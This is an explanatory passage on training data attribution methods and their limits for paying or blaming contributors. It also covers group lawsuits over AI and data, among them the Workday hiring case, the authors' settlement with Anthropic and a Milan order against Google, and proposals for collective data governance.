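More faithful methods follow the training run step by step and do not assume that it has reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared the scores from such methods with the true effect of leaving an example out of one training step and repeating all the later steps exactly. Earlier methods assumed a simpler training procedure than developers now use. Correcting this improved the match in every setting, but the correlation still ranged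 from 0.09 to 0.84, depending on the model and the size of the training steps. For the largest model, with about a billion weights, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.67. A contributor would need the developer's full training log to repeat this calculation.

The choice of method also affects whose data ranks as most influential. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on five tasks and seven models. Some methods used gradients, some used the model's internal states, and others used the similarity between texts or the words they shared. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately in how they ranked the training data, but agreement between kinds was low and varied by task. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that each kind measures a different, partial notion of influence. If a company paid people based on these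 scores, its choice of method would determine whom it paid.

### Two people who supply the same fact

Even an exact leave-one-out effect can mislead. Suppose Ana and Ben each post that a village bridge closed in 2019, and nobody else mentions it. A model learns the date if its training data include either post, so removing only one would not stop it from learning the date.

If Ana's post is removed, the model still learns the date from Ben's, so her leave-one-out effect is zero. Ben's is zero for the same reason. But if both posts are removed, the model can no longer answer. A payment rule based on leave-one-out effects pays neither Ana nor Ben, even though the company gained a correct answer from their posts.

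*Data Shapley*, which Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed as a fair way of valuing data, handles this case differently. It is based on a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. For contributor *i* among *n* contributors, the value is

φᵢ = (1/*n*) × Σ [V(S ∪ {*i*}) − V(S)] / C(*n* − 1, |S|).

- S is a group of contributors that does not include *i*, and the sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.
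- V(S) is the performance of a model trained only on that group's data.
- C(*n* − 1, |S|) is the number of groups of the same size as S.

The formula averages the gain from adding person *i* to groups of each size, then averages those results across sizes. In the example, V is 1 if the model can state the date and 0 if it cannot. Adding Ana to an empty group raises V by 1, and adding her to a group containing only Ben raises it by 0. Her value is (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and Ben's is the same. If 100 people had posted the date, each would have a value of 1/100.

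Ghorbani and Zou require that a person whose data never make a difference gets nothing, that people with identical contributions get the same value, and that a person's values for separate tasks add up. In the version above, the shares also add up to the whole gain. Leave-one-out effects don't meet this condition, since Ana's and Ben's sum to zero.

Data Shapley does not replace the leave-one-out effect, because they measure different things. Ana's half is a reasonable basis for sharing out money, but it does not predict what happens if she asks for erasure. Erasing her data alone would still change nothing. If Ben then asks for erasure too, the answer disappears completely, although their posts were identical.

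The Shapley value also has weaknesses as a basis for payment. If Ben posts the date again from another account, there are three identical posts worth a third each, and he collects two thirds. People whose data lower a model's performance get a negative value. Ghorbani and Zou calculated values for 22 British health centres whose patients' records trained a model to predict colon cancer, and Nottingham's was noticeably negative. In the other centres' data, older people were more likely to develop the disease, but Nottingham's showed no significant difference in age. It would be strange to charge its patients for taking part when they had done nothing wrong. A value also holds only for one dataset, one learning method and one measure of performance, so everyone's value can change when the developer adds data. *Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) describes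 the reliance on a fixed dataset as a fundamental limitation.

The formula also takes a lot of computation, because it requires a trained model for every possible group of contributors. With 20 contributors there are 2²⁰, or about a million, groups, and with 1,000 the number of groups has 302 digits. Ghorbani and Zou's shortcut adds the contributors one at a time in a random order, records each gain, and repeats this with new orders until the averages settle. It stops early in each order once further data barely help. With 1,000 contributors and 100 orders, this could still take up to 100,000 rounds of training, which is feasible for a small medical model but not for a large language model.

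### Repetition, chance and groups

Real training data contain far more repetition than Ana and Ben's two posts, and repetition makes the practical methods less accurate. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with four billion weights on 50 invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, TRAK, a popular method that compares compressed gradients, found the right document about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated each fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the question reduced TRAK's success to almost zero.

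Part of the cause is that, under the standard loss, a word's gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that word. At a probability of 50% the factor is 0.5, and at 99% it is 0.01. Once a model has learned a fact well, the words that state it therefore add almost nothing to the scores, and the rest of the document outweighs them. Yu and colleagues fixed some of the failures by removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points.

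Sindlinger and colleagues cite research showing that the leave-one-out effect is very sensitive to randomness in training. Suppose the probability that a model answers a question correctly varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and one person's posts raise it by 0.1 points on average. To distinguish that effect from chance, a developer would have to train about 20,000 models with the posts and 20,000 without them. So for most people, no one could afford to find out whether their data changed a particular answer.

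The effect of a group can also differ from the sum of its members' effects. Ana's and Ben's individual effects sum to zero, but together they account for the whole answer. The difference is small in the incomes example. If 50 people with incomes of 130,000 left at once, adding up their individual estimates would predict a fall of 5,000 in the average, while the true fall is about 5,260. Koh and Liang left group effects as an open question because their formula assumes that the model hardly changes.

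### Payment by score gives companies a reason to lower the score

Payment adds a difficulty that scientific use does not have, because the company paying also controls the model. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested what a company could do without breaking any rules. They trained a small language model on 20 popular books from Project Gutenberg, a library of copyright-free texts, treating five as free to use and the other 15 as works whose authors had to be paid. For each piece of generated text, an independent party ranked all the training passages by influence and divided the payment equally among the top 1,000.

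The company in the experiment could not see or question the scoring method. It only trained its model further on the authors' books, a normal way to get more value from them. In a stronger version, it also used machine unlearning to weaken what the model had learned from the free books. The table gives averages over five ways of dividing the books.

| | Original model | More training on the authors' books | More training, plus unlearning of the free books |
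|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' share of each dollar, by TRAK | $0.72 | $0.65 | $0.26 |
| Authors' share of each dollar, by LoGra | $0.72 | $0.67 | $0.60 |
| Texts whose source an AI judge recognised | 67.4% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| Next words predicted correctly in the authors' books | 68.1% | 60.5% | 48.4% |

LoGra, another gradient method, proved harder to manipulate. Unlearning cut the authors' payment by 62.5% under TRAK and 16.7% under LoGra, although the model's text resembled the source books more than before. The worst-affected author lost 88.6% under TRAK. As with repeated facts, a passage that the model has learned well has a small gradient, so its score falls, while the passages that the model was made to forget score higher.

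The experiment used a very small model, and the last row shows that it became worse at predicting the authors' actual text, so a company that cared about quality might not go so far. But further training on valuable books is routine, and it reduced payments by 9.1% under TRAK and 6.9% under LoGra without any unlearning. An author would find it hard to prove that the company had done it to save money.

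### Which legal uses the evidence supports

People who work on these methods can reply that nobody needs an exact score for every person. Developers often want to know which part of the data caused a problem, and approximate scores can help with that. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mixtures of half harmless and half faulty examples, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. The models behaved worse in general, as measured by an AI judge that scored them for traits such as "evil". When the researchers removed the examples with the highest influence scores and retrained, the harmful behaviour fell substantially in every setting they tried. Their own version, which measures influence on a concept instead of on a single answer, worked best.

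*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for writing style. The researchers removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that their method ranked highest for a generated sentence, up to 0.6% of the training data, and retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model assigned the sentence a lower probability, and the drop was larger than with three other methods. They tested only four sentences, on a small model trained on literary texts.

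These successes seem to contradict the weak effects of deletion that Luo and colleagues found. The most likely reason is that the training data differed. In Kowal and colleagues' experiment, half of the examples pushed the model in the same direction, so removing many of them had a clear effect. Luo and colleagues used more ordinary training data, where the model could learn much the same thing from other examples.

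The evidence therefore supports using influence scores to decide which sources to investigate. A developer or regulator looking into a harmful behaviour can use the scores to pick out suspicious sources, then remove those sources and retrain to confirm whether they caused it. This works best on small models, where retraining takes little compute. It could help with credit scoring, since simple formulas like the one with three inputs are close to the models on which Koh and Liang's estimates matched retraining. An authority could test whether a batch of faulty records about past borrowers had lowered an applicant's score, without showing her other people's records.

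A low influence score is a poor reason for a company to refuse erasure. The methods often miss the documents that taught the model a fact, and repetition in the data hides people who did contribute. A low score also does not rule out memorisation. A company can find a person's posts in the training data by searching for their name or text, without estimating influence. The French regulator's suggestion of testing whether the model can complete a passage about the person is also more direct than scoring influence.

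Influence scores are weak evidence in a dispute over who caused an output. Another method could produce a different list of names, and someone who ranks highly may only have mentioned one of the words in the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues warn of unfair compensation and "unwarranted blame" if people rely on the scores. Someone blamed this way would struggle to challenge the result because commercial services do not disclose their training data, as Wührl and colleagues note.

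Payment for each output has the least support, since it needs accurate individual scores that the company cannot influence. Grouping the authors does not stop the company from influencing the scores, and in Keating and colleagues' experiment all 15 lost money as a group. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes a more cautious arrangement for music, in which each creator's type of contract depends on how accurately the platform can trace songs to their catalogue. Where tracing is poor, creators could still agree on a blanket licence or on equal payments for every work on a list. Either would pay Ana and Ben the same amount, whatever the model learned from them.

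## Claims brought by groups: job applicants, authors and search users

Because they sued the AI company Anthropic as a group, authors are now receiving equal payments for books on a list, and nobody had to estimate what a model had learned from each one. Groups can also prove things that no member could prove alone, and job applicants in the United States are trying to do so against Workday, which sells recruitment software. In Milan, members of a digital rights association won an order that should change how Google answers everyone who asks it to remove a search result. In all three cases, one lawsuit replaces many separate requests, as the teachers' union's suit did in Houston.

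### Workday's screening software

Workday runs the web pages on which many employers collect job applications. Derek Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening features, and got none of them. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its AI discriminates by race, age and disability. Four other applicants over 40 joined the age claim. They describe submitting hundreds of applications with almost no success, and each received at least one automated rejection for a job whose requirements they say they met.

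Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes two of the tools. *Candidate Skills Match* extracts the skills from a job advertisement and a person's application, compares them, and tells the employer whether the match is "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can switch it off. Mobley says the other tool, *Workday Assessment Connector*, learns from an employer's past choices and recommends fewer members of a protected group if the employer tends to turn them down. Workday says it only connects employers to other companies' AI.

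The age claim relies on the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. Mobley's theory is *disparate impact*, which means that a practice can be unlawful because of its effect, even if nobody intended to disadvantage older people. Claimants have to do three things:

1. Show that the practice has a significantly worse effect on the protected group.
2. Identify the specific practice.
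3. Show that the practice caused the difference.

### Why the court let applicants sue together

On 16 May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a *collective action*, which people must sign up to join, unlike a *class action*, which covers everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. Her preliminary decision let Mobley's side notify people who might want to join. Workday could still ask her to break up the group once both sides had exchanged evidence.

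Workday argued that its software does not recommend anyone. Lin replied that the company's website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations". Workday also argued that there was no common policy to judge, because each employer chooses which features to use. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the group already excluded people whose prospective employers had not used the AI features. Lin thought that differences between the remaining employers did not defeat a claim about the overall effect of a single system.

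Finally, Workday pointed out that the applicants had different qualifications and rejection rates. Lin answered that they were alike in what mattered because all had allegedly had to "compete on unequal footing". On this reasoning, the harm is being assessed by an unfair system, which every member of the group can claim, even though an applicant can hardly ever show that a fair system would have picked them. Whether the system was unfair to people over 40 has the same answer for all of them.

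Workday suggested that the group might include "hundreds of millions" of people. Lin did not see that as a reason to leave them uninformed, because a large group would only mean that the alleged discrimination was widespread.

### How group statistics serve as evidence

Suppose the software passes 10% of applicants over 40 and 20% of younger applicants for similar jobs. The ratio of the two rates is 0.5. In 1978 US agencies adopted a rule of thumb, the *four-fifths guideline*, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. They wrote it for discrimination by race, sex, religion and national origin, not age, but the comparison works the same way.

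Chance is a poor explanation for this gap. Across both groups, 15% passed. If the software treated both groups alike, the standard error of the difference between their rates would be

√(0.15 × 0.85 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

The actual difference of 10 points is more than six times the standard error, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a billion tries. With only 20 people in each group, 2 passes against 4 would give the same ratio of 0.5, but gaps like that often occur by chance.

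Older applicants can use these figures to show that they lost out as a group, but none of them can prove that they personally did. At the younger group's pass rate, 200 older applicants would have passed instead of 100. If the two groups were equally well qualified, the software therefore wrongly rejected about 100 of the 900 older people it turned down. Each of the 900 has about a 1 in 9 chance of being among those 100, so each would probably have failed anyway.

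Even 100 rejections cannot show whether Mobley's age or his employment history counted against him, because both were part of every application. Finding out requires comparing him with similar people of other ages.

Group figures can also mislead. Suppose there are two employers, and neither treats older applicants any differently from younger ones.

| Employer | Pass rate at every age | Share of older applicants who apply there | Share of younger applicants who apply there |
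|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Lenient | 25% | 25% | 75% |

Overall, 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 25% = 10% of the older applicants pass, and 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 25% = 20% of the younger ones. The ratio is again 0.5, although age made no difference at either employer. To rule out a gap caused only by where people applied, the claimants must compare people who applied for similar jobs at the same employers. As with the credit applicant who had been in hospital, the result depends on the comparison group.

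### What Workday's applicants still have to prove

By November 2026 more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. The claimants had also asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed those classes and asked her to break up the existing group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

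Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". SCHUFA argued much the same about its credit scores. Lin had already rejected a version of Workday's argument when she refused to dismiss the case, because she found it plausible that employers delegate part of their hiring to the software. Workday now also argues that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer configures them. If that is right, there may be no single system whose effect the court can measure.

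Each member must also show that the AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of members. According to its filing, 112 of the employers had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not, yet the claimants describe the same rejection or silence from both groups. This is a strong argument against relying on members' own accounts, because a rejected applicant can't tell whether the employer used the tool.

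A worse problem for the claimants is that, according to Workday, the data it handed over do not include applicants' ages. The claimants' expert therefore did not analyse age, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Nobody can calculate the ratio without ages. The 15,000 members know their own, but the comparison also needs the ages of younger applicants, who have no reason to join.

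These are one side's arguments, and Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge refused to remove claims under Californian law from the proposed class action, because Workday has its headquarters in the state. Even if the claimants prove a difference and its cause, they could lose, because American age discrimination law permits a practice that rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

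### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

In 2024 the thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In summer 2025 Judge William Alsup found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books through pirate websites, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The remaining dispute was about copied files, which is much easier to settle book by book than a dispute about what a model learned.

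The two sides agreed on $1.5 billion, and Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Her reasons are in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers only the works on a list, and a book had to meet three conditions to get onto it:

- It was in the copies of two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, that Anthropic had downloaded.
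- It had an ISBN or an ASIN, the identifiers that booksellers and Amazon use.
- Its owner had registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication.

The list has 482,460 works. The pirate libraries held about seven million, according to Writer Beware's *The Anthropic Class Action Settlement* (2025), so about 7% of them qualified.

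By April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces a calculation by the novelist Courtney Milan, who subtracts lawyers' fees and other costs from the fund and divides the rest among the claimed works:

$1,377,538,691.54 / 440,490 ≈ $3,127 per work.

A bestseller and a forgotten monograph receive the same payment. Nobody calculated an influence score for either book, so Anthropic could not have lowered the payment by changing its model, as the company did in Keating and colleagues' experiment.

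Payments based on attribution could even have left the authors with nothing. In the settlement, Anthropic states that no part of the two pirate datasets was in the training data of any model it had released commercially, although the Associated Press describes the payments as compensation for training Claude on pirated copies. If Anthropic's statement is true, those files had a leave-one-out effect of zero on those models. The copyright owners receive money because Anthropic copied the books, regardless of what it did with them afterwards.

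In return, the owners gave up claims over the past pirating and copying of listed works. They can still sue over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards and over what its models produce, for example if Claude reproduces pages of a novel. Owners of works that are not on the list can bring their own cases.

Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them. Destroying them does not change any model. Some authors asked the judge to make Anthropic delete its models, credit sources in Claude's answers or set up a licensing scheme. She refused because these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide.

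Unlike a trained model, the list has an entry for each owner. Owners can look up a title, check who else has claimed it and dispute the proposed split. A court-appointed official decides disputes that the owners cannot resolve. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to draw up the list. That was possible here because Anthropic had downloaded identifiable files and the owners had registered their books. A person who posts on social media has no registration number, and a company that scrapes posts may keep no record of who wrote them.

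Authors received the first payments, of $2,203.56 per work, in the last week of November 2026, according to Faisal's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (2026). That is roughly 70% of each award. The rest depends on Anthropic's final payment into the fund. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market listing in November made that last $450 million due within 30 days. Owners who still disagree about how to split a work's award have to wait for a later round, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website.

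### The Milan order against Google

In the EU, people can ask a search engine to remove links from the results for their name, for example if a page about them is out of date. Lawyers often call this the right to be forgotten. It relies on the GDPR rights to erasure and objection.

Some members of Algopolio, an Italian digital rights association, complained about how Google handled these requests, and in early October 2026 a Milan court ruled in their favour. It found Google's automated replies too standardised to comply with Articles 17 and 21, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*. The court gave Google until 15 November to let people send supporting documents and to explain refusals in terms they can understand, as Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio, il Tribunale di Milano ordina a Google* (2026) reports.

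Both changes matter to someone with a good case. Suppose a search for a man's name brings up an old article about his arrest. Google could not learn of his acquittal from a standard form, but if he can attach the judgment, it has a reason to remove the link. If Google still refuses, he needs to know why before he can complain to a regulator or a court.

The order did not decide whether Google must remove any particular link. The claimants used a collective action to fix a problem with an individual right, so people with no connection to Algopolio should also benefit when they send a request.

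Such a remedy suits a search engine because search entries can be removed one by one. An index is a table of which words appear on which pages. Google can stop showing an address when someone searches for a particular person's name, without taking the page offline or changing other people's results. A court could also order a chatbot developer to accept documents and give proper reasons. That would have helped Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who received only a template reply, but OpenAI would still have had no entry about him to delete from its model.

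Google said it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal, according to Sky TG24's *Diritto all'oblio, Tribunale Milano accoglie azione contro Google* (2026). It is not publicly known whether Google met the November deadline. Coraggio's *Puoi davvero cancellare il tuo passato da Internet?* (2026), published two weeks after the deadline, describes what the court required but not whether Google had complied. No court is known to have suspended the order.

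### Representation in European law

Article 80(1) of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or go to court on their behalf, as Holmen did with noyb. Under Article 80(2), member states can also allow such organisations to act without anyone's authorisation.

Directive 2020/1828, which has applied since June 2023, goes further for consumers. Every EU country must let approved organisations sue companies that harm consumers by breaking certain EU laws, including the GDPR. An organisation can ask for two kinds of remedy:

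- An injunction, which stops a practice. The organisation does not have to prove that any consumer lost money, and consumers do not have to sign up.
- Redress, such as compensation. Each country decides whether its own consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out. Consumers who live in another country always have to opt in.

An injunction suits aggregate models because the court can examine the company's practice without tracing its effect on any one person. The consumer organisation in Cologne also asked for a ban on behalf of users in general. It lost because the judges thought Meta's training was probably lawful, not because it had failed to show how the training affected a particular user.

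Representation under Article 80(1) still needs a real person with a complaint, and regulators have disagreed about how independent that person must be. noyb used software to find websites whose cookie banners seemed to break the rules, and prepared hundreds of similar complaints. Belgium's data protection authority dismissed one about VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, as an abuse because noyb had sent its own staff to websites it had already selected and then represented those staff as complainants.

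The European Data Protection Board overturned that dismissal in Binding Decision 1/2026, published on 14 July 2026, and told the Belgian authority to examine the complaint on its merits. The Board held that an authority that dismisses a complaint as abusive must demonstrate the abuse, and should consider the aims of the complainant and the representative together. It found too little evidence that noyb had pursued its own interests instead of the complainant's.

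McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*, written by a law firm for its business clients, warns that any campaign group could now generate complaints on an industrial scale. Regulators are already slow, and Max Schrems has waited two and a half years on a complaint about his date of birth. Thousands of automated complaints could delay those of people who have suffered serious harm. But the EDPB decision only requires an authority to look at such a complaint, so a company that has followed the law can still win.

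The case for letting organisations look for violations is stronger with AI than with cookie banners, because website visitors see the banner but few people learn that a developer has used their data. For the same reason, Article 80(1) may help less with AI. A member of noyb's staff can easily prove that they visited a website, but someone who suspects that their old forum posts are in a scraped dataset may be unable to prove it. An injunction under the Directive avoids that difficulty.

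### Small payments

Several authors objected that $3,000 was too little, because American law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. The settlement was worth taking unless an author expected a better than 2% chance of winning the maximum (3,127 / 150,000 is about 0.021). A separate lawsuit costs far more than $3,000. Martínez-Olguín noted that the most common award in copyright cases is the ordinary minimum, $750, and that the authors could have lost at trial and received nothing.

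Many authors will not receive the whole sum, because the default for most books still under a publishing contract is an equal split between author and publisher. Writer Beware estimates that the publisher Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, will receive about $21 million, and quotes authors who resent sharing the money. A list can easily establish which works count, but it doesn't settle who deserves the money for them.

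### Lawyers' incentives

Lawyers who work for a share of the proceeds may want to settle sooner than their clients. Suppose they take 12.5%, the share that the authors' lawyers eventually asked for. A settlement of $1.5 billion would guarantee them $187.5 million. Suppose a trial is equally likely to bring $4 billion or nothing. The group would get $2 billion on average, and each member could probably afford the risk, with only a few thousand dollars at stake. The lawyers would get $250 million on average, but they would have a 50% chance of working for years without pay.

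Martínez-Olguín thought that a fee of 12.5% would be a windfall. She multiplied the value of the hours the lawyers had worked or expected to work, about $27 million, by 3.75, which gave a fee of about $101.6 million, or 6.8% of the fund. She held back a tenth of the fee until the lawyers account for how the settlement money was distributed. The Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) calculates the fee at about $2,953 an hour and notes that each of the three named authors received $15,000, the price of about five hours of their lawyers' time. Three other law firms, two of them acting jointly, have appealed over the fees, after the court decided that only the lawyers it had appointed could be paid.

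High lawyers' fees still have a purpose, because no single author would spend millions of dollars to recover $3,000, and the lawyers would have earned nothing if they had lost. Unions and organisations such as noyb do not depend on winning money, so they can pursue changes that pay nobody. However, their members and donors influence which cases they choose.

### Members who disagree or never took part

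Settlements also bind class members who wanted a different outcome, unless they opt out. An author who wanted Claude deleted had to choose between the money and a separate lawsuit. The owners of 1,802 works opted out in time, and about 100 authors and publishers who opted out are now suing Anthropic themselves. The judge received 54 objections or comments, some from people outside the class, and overruled all the objections.

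Owners who did nothing fared worst. Nobody claimed 41,970 of the listed works. Even if these include every opted-out work, the owners of about 40,000 works get no money and have still lost their claims about past copying. The missing claims also raised the payment for each claimed work by about $270, from the roughly $2,855 it would have been if owners had claimed every work on the list.

The judge could reasonably hold silent owners to the deal, because the administrator had sent notices covering 99.5% of the works, and those notices did not come back as undeliverable. But the novelist Laura Esquivel, who lives in Mexico and speaks Spanish, said that she could not understand the notice. A stroke delayed her request to opt out until seven weeks after the deadline of 9 February 2026. The judge allowed her request but refused a later one from Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly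 Hills, because the administrator had sent three notices to his address.

Mobley's age claim avoids this problem because it covers only people who sign up, but few do. Even if only a million applicants were eligible, far fewer than Workday suggested, the 15,000 who joined would be 1.5% of them. The rest keep their right to sue, but hardly any will use it, since they may not know that Workday's software assessed them.

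## Proposals for collective control of data

The job applicants and authors who sued as groups did so after companies had acted. Some scholars want societies to decide in advance which uses of data to allow, because one person's data can affect people who never consented. Activists and entrepreneurs have set up trusts, cooperatives and unions that try to give groups some control over data under existing law.

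### Adam's tattoo

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, distinguishes two kinds of relationship that data create. *Vertical* relationships connect a person to the organisation that collects their data, and *horizontal* relationships connect that person to everyone who resembles them in some way the data reveal. Privacy law mostly regulates vertical relationships, but Viljoen argues that companies collect data mainly for the horizontal ones, because they can use patterns in some people's data to predict or influence what others do.

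In one of her examples, prison staff photograph the tattoo of a man called Adam, and a company uses the picture in software that recognises gang tattoos. The police then detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. If Adam had a right to refuse, he would probably use it, and that would protect both men.

But suppose Adam has left his gang and regrets joining it. He posts the picture on a website for tattoo enthusiasts and labels it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. The company buys the website and builds the same software. Adam has no complaint, since he shared the picture freely and approves of how the company uses it. The police still detain Ben. If Ben contributed nothing to the software, he has nothing to erase from it, and he has no say over what Adam posts.

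In *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, Viljoen gives the example of a DNA test, which also reveals information about the customer's relatives. "I cannot consent on behalf of another," she writes, but in practice the customer's agreement has that effect.

Neither of the usual proposals for reform would help Ben. Treating data as property would require the company to pay Adam, and Adam would still share the picture if the law gave him more control over his data.

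### Waterorg and Watercorp

Viljoen applies the argument to two imaginary organisations that record how much water households use. Watercorp, a company, sells what it learns about people's habits to advertisers, insurers, lenders and employers. Waterorg, the public water authority of a town prone to drought, uses the data to reduce consumption and to plan how to share water fairly during shortages. The driest districts are also the poorest, so their residents would suffer most from a bad plan.

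If individual rights are the only test, the same standard applies to both organisations. Each acts properly if and only if households either gave meaningful consent and could opt out, or received a fair price.

A resident called Cate objects to Waterorg's data collection because she expects the resulting plan to restrict her water use. Opting out would not help her, since Waterorg can learn about her household from similar ones nearby. Her real interest is in what Waterorg may do with everyone's data. Other residents also have an interest in Cate's choice, because a plan based on poor data would be worse for the whole town.

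Suppose the town has 1,000 households. The 900 without gardens each use 300 litres a day, and the 100 with gardens each use 900, so the average is 360.

- If one household with a garden opts out, the average that Waterorg calculates falls by about half a litre.
- If 900 random households opt out, the average is typically wrong by about 17 litres.
- If only the 100 households with gardens opt out, the average comes out at 300. That is 60 litres too low, and Waterorg may plan for too little water.

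Cate's refusal on its own changes almost nothing, but a hundred refusals from similar households could leave everyone else short.

Viljoen concludes that Watercorp's main fault is that households cannot influence the purposes for which it uses data about all of them, rather than a lack of consent or payment. Waterorg's data collection could be legitimate even if it were compulsory, provided that public institutions represent everyone it affects. Her models include census offices, statistical agencies and libraries, which hold data under strict rules on purpose and confidentiality.

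Viljoen's comparison changes both the purpose of the collection and who controls it, which helps her case. Suppose Waterorg's elected board voted to sell the data to insurers, with the richer districts carrying the vote. Viljoen could still object, because by democracy she means that people relate to one another as equals, not only that a majority decides. A sale that deepens a group's disadvantage fails that standard however many people vote for it. This protects the poorer districts in principle, but people disagree about which uses deepen inequality, and someone has to settle the disagreement.

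### Predictive privacy

The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff, in *Predictive privacy* (2023), reaches a similar conclusion by examining what companies can infer about people. He cites Kosinski and colleagues (2013), who found that Facebook "likes" could predict traits such as sexual orientation, religion and drug use. To train such a model, a company only needs some users who state the trait openly. If 1% of two billion users did so, the company would have 20 million examples and could then estimate the trait for everyone else, including people who deliberately left the field blank. Even if 99% of those who stated it withdrew the information before training, 200,000 examples would remain.

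Mühlhoff defines *predictive privacy* so that an organisation violates it by predicting personal information about someone, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction need not be correct. An employer who rejects an applicant because a model predicts depression has violated her predictive privacy even if she never becomes depressed.

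He does not exempt accurate predictions, for two reasons. A model uses a rate for a population to guess about one person, as the bank did with the loan applicant it refused. Accurate predictions can also do great harm, for instance if insurers refuse to cover people who are likely to fall ill.

*Group privacy*, a related idea, protects groups, or people as members of a group. Mühlhoff prefers his own concept because a prediction can harm one person without harming a whole group in the same way.

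Data protection has mostly guarded against theft and re-identification. In the 1990s, for example, Latanya Sweeney found the Massachusetts governor's medical record in hospital data from which the state had removed the names. Better anonymisation, including differential privacy, makes re-identification harder but does not prevent predictions about people who were never in the data. Mühlhoff adds that promises of anonymity make people more willing to share the data that such predictions require.

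He therefore wants to regulate the making of models, before anyone applies them to a particular person. Among his proposals are to:

- limit anonymous data and trained models to approved purposes, such as health research or spam filtering;
- require companies to register predictive models and perhaps get permission before creating them;
- stop accepting one person's consent where the data also affect others;
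- let affected groups, or the public, inspect a model and have it corrected or deleted if it discriminates.

The European Data Protection Board's test for anonymous models does not address his concern, because a model that has memorised no one's personal data could pass it and still predict illnesses in people outside its training data.

The proposals are broad. Mühlhoff counts simple statistics as predictive models, so a lender that uses a district's average income to set credit limits might need permission to calculate that average. A regulator could cope only by exempting most models, and people would then argue about the exemptions. The limit on consent is just as broad, since almost any data can reveal something about other people. Viljoen illustrates the drawback with Amy, who does not want anyone to infer that she is pregnant. A ban on collecting data about early pregnancy would protect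 her, but it would also stop others from using a helpful fertility app.

### Trusts, cooperatives and unions

Smaller experiments have begun without new legislation. By 2021 the Mozilla Foundation had listed 110 alternative ways of governing data. *Data protection beyond data rights* (Duncan, 2023) examines four kinds of organisation that act for people whose data companies collect.

| Organisation | Who decides | Whom the decisions bind |
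|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Trustees, who in the strict version have a legal duty to serve the beneficiaries | People in the trust, and companies that accept its terms |
| Data cooperative | Members, typically with one vote each | Members, and companies that use the cooperative's data |
| Data union | Members or their representatives | Members, and any company that agrees to bargain |
| Decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), run on a blockchain | Holders of digital tokens, often with more votes for more tokens | Token holders, and buyers of the data |

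Sidewalk Labs, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, proposed a prominent data trust to manage data from public spaces in a new district of Toronto, but it abandoned the development and the trust never opened. Johns Hopkins Medicine runs a data trust that governs how its hospitals and clinics share information with each other and with outside partners, though this seems closer to good internal management than to control by patients.

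Other advocates want people to choose a trustee who would exercise their data rights for them. According to Duncan, EU law does not allow people to delegate those rights in this way, although organisations such as noyb can complain on their behalf.

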